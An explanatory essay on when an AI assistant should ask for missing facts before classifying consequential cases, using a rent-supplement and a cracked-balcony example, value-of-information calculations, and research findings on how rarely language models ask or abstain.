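# When an AI assistant should ask for facts before classifying a consequential case

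## What is the choice between asking and inferring?

People now ask AI assistants the kinds of questions they used to take to a benefits office, a nurse or a bank. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask which category it falls into, such as eligible or ineligible, urgent or able to wait. *Consequential categorization* is placing a person, case or product in a category that triggers legal, medical or financial consequences. The *description* is the account the assistant gets at the start, usually short and usually from a non-expert. Often the category depends on a fact the description leaves out, which the assistant must then find out or assume.

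Suppose a town pays a rent supplement to tenants who have lost their jobs. Applicants must have less than 10,000 in savings and can't rent from a close relative. A woman tells an assistant that she is 58, lost her job in March, pays 600 a month for two rooms in the town, and has 4,000 in the bank. She asks whether she qualifies. She does if her landlord is a stranger, but not if he is her brother, in which case she will have to repay any money the town sends her by mistake. She doesn't mention the landlord, probably because she doesn't realize he matters.

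The landlord's relation to her is a *decisive fact*, meaning that it can change which category is correct. Her age isn't decisive because the scheme has no age rule, and neither is the exact size of her savings as long as it stays under the limit. Whether a fact is decisive also depends on the other facts. If she had 40,000 in savings, she would fail the savings test whoever owned the building, so asking about the landlord would waste her time.

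An assistant that replies "yes, you qualify" has assumed that the landlord is a stranger. *Inferring* means filling in an unstated fact from the description or from what is typical, without checking it. *Premature classification* means assigning a category while a decisive fact is unknown. The reply is premature even if the landlord is a stranger, because the assistant was right only by luck. Not every inference makes a classification premature, though. The assistant also infers that the 4,000 is all the woman's savings rather than one of several accounts, and many people would accept that. How sure the assistant needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

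### Where the assumed landlord comes from

A language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, and it learns those estimates from a vast body of writing. If most tenants in that writing rent from strangers, and nothing in the message points elsewhere, then the words that fit a stranger come out likelier. Roughly, the model behaves as if it were computing a weighted sum:

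P(label | description) = Σ P(label | description, v) × P(v | description)

Here v ranges over the possible values of the missing fact. Suppose one in ten of the people who send such messages rents from a relative. Then "qualifies" has a probability of 0.9 and "does not qualify" has 0.1. The assistant gives only the more likely label, so its answer doesn't show the 0.1 probability that she does not qualify. She would read the same "You qualify" if she had said that her landlord was a stranger.

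*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on how chatbots should handle uncertainty, uses a sum of the same form for a related unknown, the task the user has in mind. The paper describes several extremes to avoid, including filling gaps from the model's priors (its assumptions before it has any evidence about the case), asking endless questions, and giving a long, vague answer that tries to cover everything.

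The use of typical values in AI predates language models. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed that a mind or a program handles a new situation by retrieving a stored "frame", such as a stereotype of a child's birthday party, with slots for the details. The slots normally start out filled with default values, which better information can replace. A programmer could, at least in principle, list which slots in a frame still held a default, but a language model's reply doesn't come with such a list.

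### Why some inference is unavoidable

The assistant should still make some inferences. The woman also didn't say which floor she lives on, what she did for a living, or whether she owns a bicycle. Kirchhof and colleagues contrast this with a table that has a few empty cells. A table has a fixed number of columns, but there is no limit to the context a message might be missing. Almost none of that context bears on the supplement, and an assistant that insisted on all of it would never reach an answer.

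Listeners constantly infer things that a speaker hasn't said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* shows how much they add with the example "Tom finished writing a paper and went skating". People understand that Tom skated after finishing the paper, although the sentence doesn't state the order. The linguist Stephen Levinson stated one such habit as a rule of thumb, which a review on LINGUIST List reports as "what is simply described is stereotypically exemplified". A speaker who describes something in plain words is entitled to expect the hearer to picture the ordinary version, and a speaker with an unusual case in mind is supposed to say so.

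Under this convention, the tenant's silence is some evidence that her landlord isn't her brother, since she might have mentioned it if he were. But the convention relies on speakers knowing which departures from the ordinary matter to the hearer, and a non-expert asking about an unfamiliar rule doesn't know that. Renting from her brother may seem unremarkable to her. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that users can't be expected to anticipate every detail their assistant will need. So silence is decent evidence about facts a layperson would recognize as important, but not about facts that matter only because of a clause in the scheme's rules.

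### Why a label is riskier to guess than a draft

Many requests to assistants leave plenty of room for guessing. Someone who asks for a retirement party toast without giving a length will usually be happy with any sensible length. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of what a user wants from an open-ended request. If the user left out an aspect because they don't care about it, any reasonable assumption will do. This doesn't apply to the tenant who hasn't said whether her landlord is her brother, because that is a matter of fact rather than preference.

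The two outputs are also used differently. Somebody reads the toast before delivering it and can see that it is too long. The tenant who is told "you qualify" applies, may turn down a cheaper room, and plans her year around the money. If the assistant works inside the town's software, the word "eligible" goes into a field, another program calculates a payment from it, and no later step returns to the question about the landlord. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) finds that models rarely ask, and warns that a silent best guess can spread errors into later decisions in this way.

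The reader also can't easily catch the error, because a one-word label doesn't show the facts behind it. A longer answer with reasons and references may be no better. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write research reports, describes how people who rely on a well-cited answer to a question other than the one they meant, in medicine or policy for instance, may draw conclusions that don't apply to their situation. For the tenant, an explanation that correctly quotes the savings limit and compares it with her 4,000 would only make the wrong answer more convincing.

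### Five ways to respond

The assistant can *infer* who the landlord is and answer. This is fast, and the answer will be right for most tenants. The assistant can also briefly state the inference ("I am assuming that you don't rent from a relative"), which gives the tenant a chance to object. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that cancel bookings and delete files, accepts this kind of disclosure as a justification for acting, provided it reaches the user while the act can still be undone. Telling the tenant after she has given up the cheaper room would not meet that condition.

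The assistant can ask a *clarifying question*, meaning a question intended to obtain a missing fact or settle an ambiguity before it assigns a category. She can answer "Are you related to your landlord?" in a few seconds, but to ask it, the assistant has to notice that the fact is missing and that the category depends on it.

Sometimes the assistant can look the fact up. With access to the town's files, it might find her lease. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. Only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the airline's own system holds the ticket number, so asking for it is a nuisance. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction a rule for the agent, which should look when a lookup that changes nothing can settle the point and ask when none can. They also prove that if everything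 the agent can read would look the same whether or not the assumption holds, the agent will act equally often in both situations until it asks somebody. This limit applies to the lease, which gives the landlord's name, because a married sister or a brother-in-law may well have a different surname from the tenant's.

A *conditional answer* gives a category for each possible value of the missing fact, such as "You qualify unless your landlord is a close relative." *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a set of test questions with several valid answers, uses a stricter version that lists each answer with its preconditions. When one fact is missing, the format is hard to improve on, because it needs no extra turn and shows the reader every possible result. It quickly becomes unwieldy as more facts are missing. Four yes-or-no facts allow sixteen combinations, though some will share a label. The format also leaves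 the last step of the classification to the reader, who has to know which branch applies to her, and it is no use to a program that accepts only a single word in a field.

Finally, the assistant can *defer*, withholding the category until it has more facts or a human decides, and ideally saying what is missing. "I can't tell you until I know who your landlord is" is a useful deferral, whereas "Please consult the housing office" doesn't tell her what the office will want to know.

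The assistant can easily combine these responses, for example by giving the conditional answer and asking which branch applies, or by reading the lease first and asking only if the name leaves the matter open. No single response is best in every case. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, compare guessing, answering for several readings, and asking. They note that a list of readings is cumbersome on a small screen or in a spoken reply, and that some users dislike long exchanges. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, add that the choice depends on whether one reading is clearly the most likely and whether the user values speed or care more.

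### Four kinds of uncertainty

The right response also depends on why the assistant is unsure. Researchers have traditionally divided uncertainty into *epistemic*, which more knowledge would remove, and *aleatoric*, which would remain regardless. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division loses its meaning in a conversation. Uncertainty about who the tenant's landlord is would be aleatoric if the conversation ended after her first message, but not if the assistant could ask one more question. When choosing a response, it is more useful to ask where the missing information could come from.

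The landlord's identity is a *missing fact*, because the tenant's message is clear but doesn't include it. *Ambiguous wording* is a different defect, where the information is there but can be read in more than one way. If she had written that she rents from "the Hallorans, who are family", she might have meant cousins or very old friends. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, distinguishes the two and expects a different refusal for each. The tenant can clear up both, because she knows who her landlord is and what she meant.

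She cannot resolve *an unclear or contested rule*. Suppose she rents from a company in which her brother owns half the shares, and the scheme nowhere defines "rents from a close relative". Even if she answers every question about the company, the label will still be in doubt. The standard example in legal philosophy is H. L. A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a "penumbra" where its application is uncertain. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in everyday speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose.

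Courts can have all the facts and still disagree about how to classify a case. In *Garner v Burr*, a British case from 1951 discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, a man had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind his tractor. The law forbade using a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was, citing the damage that iron tyres do to roads. Asking Mr Burr for more facts would not have settled the disagreement. Fuller's truck illustrates a further difficulty for an assistant, since which facts are decisive depends on how one reads the rule. The truck's being on a pedestal matters only to someone who thinks the rule's purpose counts. In such cases an assistant can report the competing readings,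 or defer to whoever has the authority to choose between them.

The remaining kind is *a gap in the model's own knowledge*. The town may have lowered its savings limit last month, after the model's training ended. The assistant should look the rule up rather than ask the user, who came to it because she doesn't know the rules. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a lack of documents from a lack of ability, where the model has what it needs but fails to work out the answer. For a lack of ability, it recommends longer reasoning or a stronger model.

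Knowledge gaps can hide the other kinds of gap. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example of a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model with information about only one of the films can't recognize that the question is ambiguous. Similarly, a model with no information about the exclusion of relatives has no reason to ask whether the landlord is a relative. It will answer quickly and confidently, without any sense of uncertainty that would lead it to ask. An assistant therefore often has to look up the rule before it can work out what to ask the person.

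Li and colleagues separate uncertainty the user can resolve from uncertainty she can't. Their system generates several versions of what the user might want and works out the best next step under each. If the best step differs between versions, the system asks the user; if the step is unclear even within a single version, it looks for evidence elsewhere. The method measures total uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and divides it into these two parts. The same division works for labels if the versions describe possible facts instead of possible goals. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the landlord is a relative, the total is about 0.47 bits, all of it from differences between versions, so the user's answer removes it. In the case of the half-owned company, with an even split over what the rule means, one full bit remains after she answers. The assistant can't tell from this measure whether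 that bit comes from a vague rule or from a model that hasn't read the rule properly, so it has to consult the text of the scheme.

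## When is a question worth its cost?

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before making it. Counting bits measures only how unsure the assistant is. Asking the tenant whether she owns a bicycle might remove a full bit of uncertainty without changing her label. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

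### A cracked balcony

Suppose the town also has an assistant that sorts reports of damaged balconies. If the assistant labels a report "high risk", the town closes the balcony and sends an inspector the same day. If it labels the report "low risk", the balcony waits for the yearly inspection. A man writes that there is a crack in the floor of his balcony, but he doesn't say whether it also shows on the underside. For simplicity, assume that the crack is dangerous if it does and harmless if it doesn't. Of the people who send such messages, 20% have a dangerous balcony.

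The town assigns a loss of 100 to labeling a dangerous balcony "low risk", 10 to labeling a harmless one "high risk", and 1 to asking a question. The assistant first compares the two labels without asking anything. "Low risk" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and "high risk" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its best choice without asking is therefore "high risk", even though the balcony is probably harmless.

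It then considers each answer the man might give. If he truthfully reports that the crack shows underneath, "high risk" is correct, and if he truthfully reports that it doesn't, "low risk" is correct. Neither classification results in a loss, so asking reduces the expected loss from 8 to 0. Subtracting the question's cost of 1 leaves a net gain of 7.

The same steps work for any question:

net value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now) − (cost of asking)

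Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, so a loss of 8 is a utility of −8, and the sum for the balcony is 0 − (−8) − 1 = 7. The gain depends on how likely the danger was to begin with, and on what the two errors cost:

| Chance of danger | Expected loss from "low risk" | Expected loss from "high risk" | Net gain from asking | Net gain if both errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
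| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If answers are truthful and we use the town's own costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is between 1% and 90%. Outside that range, choosing one of the labels without asking has an expected loss smaller than the cost of the question.

### Answers that may be wrong

Suppose the man leans over the railing at dusk and guesses, and he is right only 60% of the time, whether or not the crack shows underneath. If he says it does, the chance of danger rises from 20% to about 27%. If he says it doesn't, the chance falls to about 14%. Because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, "high risk" is the better label whenever the chance is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The assistant would choose "high risk" after either answer, so the question is worth nothing and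 asking it loses 1.

His answer can affect the classification only if he is right more than about 71% of the time, because a "no" then lowers the chance of danger below 9%. The question is worth its cost only if he is right more than 75% of the time. A less reliable answer can still be worth having when the labels are nearly tied. If the chance of danger had been 9% at the start, even an answer with a 60% chance of being right would have gained slightly more than it cost.

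### What a confidence threshold leaves out

Asking whenever the model's confidence in its label falls below a fixed level, say 90%, is a simpler rule, but it can't account for how bad each mistake would be. At a 5% chance of danger, the model is 95% sure that the balcony is harmless, so it would not ask, even though asking would gain 4. At a 95% chance of danger, it is just as sure of the opposite label, but asking would be a waste. Asking is worthwhile only in the first case because a wrong label there would mean a loss of 100, compared with 10 in the second.

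The rule does work when both errors cost the same. C. K. Chow analyzed classifiers that may refuse to classify an item in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for two labels: if an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the classifier should refuse when the probability of a label lies between c and 1 − c. If both errors about the balcony cost 10 and a refusal costs 1, then c is 0.1 and the classifier should refuse between 10% and 90%, which is exactly a 90% confidence threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds the condition that a refusal must cost more than a correct label and less than a wrong one. Chow's rule assumes a fixed refusal cost, which suits deferral to a human official whose time costs the same in every case. The value of a question also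 depends on how far the assistant can trust the answer.

Medicine has a closer match in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two. If the man on the balcony is right 90% of the time, the corresponding thresholds are about 2% and 42%, compared with 1% and 90% when his answers were truthful. The upper threshold drops so far because a mistaken "no" would move a dangerous balcony to the yearly inspection, at a cost of 100.

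Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that this method leads to too little testing because it treats every result as simply positive or negative, while many tests give a graded reading. Questions may be undervalued for the same reason. An answer such as "Yes, and there are bits of concrete on the patio below" gives more information than a plain yes, so a calculation that allows only for yes and no will undervalue asking.

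Software made this kind of choice long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Its designers could list the outcomes in advance because it helped with only one task. A general assistant has to work out the possible labels, facts and questions from each conversation.

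### Letting a language model do the calculation

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) get these inputs from the language model itself. The model assigns a probability to each possible hidden fact, such as each disease a patient might have, and generates a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, adds the imagined answer to the conversation, and estimates the probabilities again. The method then computes the net value of every question and asks the user the one with the highest value. If no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and commits to an answer.

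They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025, on four tasks. In one, the model guessed which of 100 animals a player had in mind, for a reward of 1. In another, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases, starting from real chats between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. It also predicted which of three flights a traveler would prefer, and shopped online from requests with details removed. The alternative policies were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop asking, or ask until its stated confidence passed a threshold.

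The calculation matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, with a cost of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the calculation and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold. For example, in one pair of conversations, the model with a 90% threshold stopped after asking a patient nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. With the calculation, the model continued because the estimated value of another question was 0.70, far above its cost, and it eventually diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the model using the calculation stopped at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the threshold would have required nine more questions.

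The method's advantage depends partly on the penalty for each question, and it is most useful when that penalty is moderate. At a penalty of 0.01, a policy of always asking 20 questions about an animal and ten about a patient scored 14.40, slightly more than the method. At 0.05, that policy scored 6.00 and the method scored 9.07. In the same mixed game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method lost to a 50% confidence threshold at 0.10, and at 0.20 it did worse than asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, it should do worse than asking nothing only through bad luck, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. It is more likely that the model overestimated what it would learn.

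### When the probabilities are wrong

The whole calculation depends on the model's own probabilities, which are useful if they are *calibrated*, meaning things the model gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Dong and colleagues found reasonable calibration in the animal game but worse calibration in the diagnoses, where more was at stake.

An error in the assistant's probability estimate does damage when it crosses a cut-off. If the man's answer is sure to be truthful, the assistant should ask at any chance of danger from 1% to 90%, so it could mistake a 20% chance for 60% and still do the right thing. But if it puts a 5% chance at 0.5%, it will label the balcony "low risk" without asking. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule likewise requires knowing only which side of a cut-off the probability is on. *Multiple Reject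 Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for the different classes.

Even a well-calibrated model might not act on its probabilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models a point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a mistake that ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only for a model that is at least 99% sure. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, kept answering nearly every question on a very hard exam, whatever the penalty. When the researchers applied the correct cut-off to the models' stated confidence, all ten lost less. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But no model scored above zero,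 so their stated confidence was still too high for the cut-off to do better than abstaining on every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated miscalibration from failure to follow a stated threshold in twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that let the models reply "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed almost nothing. Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means disregarding it, they scored 0.037. Miscalibration can't explain that score, since the models no longer had to estimate their chance of being correct.

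Larger models respond more. In a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, as summarized by Moon, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored lower than if they had never answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when each of four models abstained. These findings would make sense if models tend to abstain on the questions they are less sure of, but don't move the cut-off as far as the stakes require. All these experiments let models abstain rather than ask, but asking depends on the same comparison of a probability with a cut-off.

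One remedy is to take the comparison away from the model. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, had a small IBM model, Granite 4 Micro, schedule meetings from requests that lacked up to four required details. With all four missing, the model succeeded in 10% of runs when a single prompt left it to choose between asking and scheduling. It succeeded every time when it only judged whether the details were complete and a fixed rule determined the next step. The separation also made a failure in another model, Llama 3 8B, easy to trace. The model correctly detected that the meeting's length was missing, and the rule correctly called for a question, but the model then asked when the meeting should start. Sun fixed this by allowing questions only about missing details.

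Sun's task is easier than most classification because a meeting always needs the same four details and nobody has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Correcting the probabilities is harder in general. Moon adjusted the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied an outside threshold to another set. At a threshold of 75%, this did worse than just adding the "I abstain" line. A town that tuned its assistant on balcony cases would have to check it again before using it for roofs.

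### Who sets the costs, and who pays them

A confidence threshold implies how many questions it is worth asking to prevent an error such as a collapsed balcony, even though nobody can look that number up. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 95% sure treats every error as exactly as bad as asking 20 questions, since a 5% chance of an error that bad is equivalent to asking one question. The town would probably reject that figure if it saw it written down.

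Rough figures are often enough to decide whether to ask. If the chance of danger is 20% and answers are truthful, asking is worthwhile as long as a miss is more than 5 times as bad as having to ask, and a false alarm more than 1.25 times as bad. Officials who disagree about whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad can still agree to ask. Less reliable answers leave less room for error in the figures. The man who was right 60% of the time wasn't worth asking when a miss was 100 times as bad as asking. He would be worth asking if it were 40 times as bad, because the two labels would then be equally good before he answered, and his answer could decide between them.

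Adding up costs that fall on different people is a harder problem. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study it in *When to Ask a Question*, using a mathematical model of preferences. Each user has a set of yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups, whose tastes are opposite apart from some random exceptions. The assistant can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. It gains one point for each preference it asks about but loses one point for asking, so a question can raise its score only through what it reveals about the user's other preferences.

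They prove that when the groups are equally large and there are more than two preferences, asking one question is best at some levels of randomness and asking none is best at others. With ten preferences, guessing them all without asking scores five points on average. If each preference is an exception 10% of the time, asking one question leaves nine guesses that are each right 82% of the time, for about 7.4 points. If exceptions occur 40% of the time, asking the same question yields about 4.7 points, so the assistant should guess without asking.

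They also prove that sometimes no level of randomness makes a question worthwhile. Suppose there are three preferences and nine in ten users belong to the majority. If everyone follows their group exactly, guessing the majority's tastes scores 2.7 on average. Asking one question would identify the user's group with certainty, but it would leave only two preferences to guess, for a score of at most 2. The best policy on average is therefore to ask nobody, which makes all three guesses wrong for every minority user.

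The balcony assistant has the same property. When the chance of danger is 0.5%, asking 200 people does 200 units of harm and prevents one miss that does 100, so the assistant asks nobody. This spares the 199 people with harmless balconies a small nuisance each, but the person with the dangerous one bears the whole loss. If the town finds that unacceptable, it has to give a miss more weight or stop judging policies by the average harm they do.

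Park and colleagues try the second course by giving more weight to users who do badly. In their model, as this weight grows, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to zero, because each question takes away as much as it adds and asking all of them would leave everyone with nothing. The result was different when they used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and deducted 0.3 points per question. Four questions gave the best average result, nine were best with a large weight on users who do badly, and all ten were best with a larger one. Asking all ten could be best there because it still left each person with 7 of the 10 points. They acknowledge that in reality the burden of answering differs from person to person.

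### Knowing when to stop

Valuing questions one at a time, as above, can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose another balcony is dangerous if its crack has changed width since last year and safe otherwise. The town can ask whether the crack was wide or narrow then, and whether it is wide or narrow now. If both answers to each question are equally likely and the two questions are independent, the chance that the crack has changed is 50%, and it is still 50% after either question alone is answered. Neither question alone would change the assistant's label, so it puts the net value of each at −1 and closes the balcony at an expected loss of 5. Asking both would have removed that loss for a cost of 2.

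Asking both questions in one message solves this case if the assistant thinks of the pair. Checking every pair takes more work, because five yes-or-no questions have 10 possible answers, while the 10 pairs among them have 40 combinations of answers, and the number grows quickly for longer sequences. Statisticians treat the general task as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which the decision-maker compares stopping now with the best that could come from continuing, including all later chances to stop.

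In *CaRT*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make that comparison without computing it. They took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and had a separate model attempt a diagnosis after every answer. They looked for the point where one exchange raised the separate model's success rate by at least 50%, and used the conversation up to that point as an example of when to stop. To make a matching example of when to continue, they replaced the last exchange with one that left the success rate below 30%. Because the two conversations are equally long, the trained model can't learn to stop just because it has asked a lot of questions.

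Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-3B, a small one from 2024) rarely stopped asking questions, however much the patient had revealed. After ordinary training on good stopping points, it stopped more often as a conversation grew longer, regardless of the content. After training on the paired examples, it tended to stop when the decisive information arrived, and its diagnoses were more accurate than when it asked a fixed number of questions in conversations of the same average length. The advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which it hadn't trained on, but the other two versions did worse there than the fixed number of questions.

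Another reason to stop asking is that extra text can lead a language model to latch onto irrelevant details, as Liu and colleagues note. An unnecessary question may therefore reduce accuracy as well as take up the user's time. An extra answer would never make an ideal decision-maker's choice worse, because it could disregard the answer. Liu and Gottron's *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support* proposes using the method in maternal health programs, where an assistant would question officials about unclear priorities before committing to a plan for distributing resources.

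The trained model decides only when to stop, and another model picks the questions, so the trained model can't search for a useful pair of questions. Its training also counts every wrong diagnosis the same, whether the patient has a rash or a heart attack. To use the method on balconies, the town would have to score each stopping point by its own costs of 100 and 10. Otherwise the assistant would learn to stop once it was probably right, and when the chance of danger is 5%, an answer of "safe" is probably right before the assistant asks anything.

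## Do language models ask when facts are missing?

An assistant can weigh whether a question is worth asking only after it notices that a fact is missing. In the rent supplement case, it has to notice that the tenant hasn't said who her landlord is, decide to ask instead of answering anyway, and ask about her landlord rather than her age. A model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next, so a single score for handling missing information doesn't show which step failed.

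### Calling a question ambiguous, then answering it

Su and Cardie tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, they asked ten models to answer the questions, and another model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the other, they asked the same ten models whether each question was ambiguous.

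GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but when it had to answer them it asked for clarification only 0.5% of the time. Refusals were also rare. Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86%. The results for six of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
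|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The models' knowledge was weaker than Su and Cardie's description of this pattern, "knowing but not showing", suggests. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. Some of the apparent awareness is just a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility. GPT-4.1 did better, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, yet it almost never asked for clarification.

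The Claude models asked most often, but some of their questions were unnecessary. *Ask recall* is the share of cases needing a question in which the model asks, and *ask precision* is the share of its questions that were needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a recall of 4.9% and a precision of about 55%. Choosing questions at random would have given a precision of 57.5%, the share of ambiguous questions in the sample.

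When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the models answered more accurately but asked even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Haiku almost stopped asking about clear questions, which raised its precision to about 87%, though on only about 16 questions. GPT-4o also became worse at recognizing ambiguity, falling from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages mainly act as a sign that the question is answerable.

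That could be a problem for an assistant that has to read a scheme's rules before it can tell what to ask. The effect may not carry over, though, because an encyclopedia article often contains an answer, while a page of rules may show which fact is missing.

### How often do unstated assumptions turn out right?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied a different kind of gap, requirements left out of prompts. They collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for software that explains code, gives travel advice or writes product descriptions. Each prompt stated only half the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

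*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites the 41.1% as the rate at which models silently assume values for omitted facts. The original figure counts successful guesses about what a developer wants, so it doesn't measure how often models make unfounded assumptions about a person's case.

The breakdown of that figure is more relevant to classification. Models reliably guessed 71% of the requirements about format, but only 23% of those that apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather. The exclusion of tenants who rent from a relative also applies only to some people. The guesses also changed between versions of the same model. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to write text that was easy to skim without being asked. An assistant that happens to ask about landlords could likewise stop after an update, unless its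 instructions require the question.

### Reasoning that finds the gap and then fills it

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as abstention, including "I don't know", a caveat or a clarifying question, so its scores don't show how often models asked for the missing fact.

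Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. That average comes from only two pairs, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Letting s1.1 reason longer made its answers more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, and worsened it on some datasets. More reasoning effort had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

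Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that the chains of reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened, using a model to check each chain for signs that it had identified a missing premise. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning identified the gap in 53% of cases, but the model abstained in only 21%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figures were 45% and 19%. Both models therefore abstained in only about 40% of the cases where their reasoning had identified the gap.

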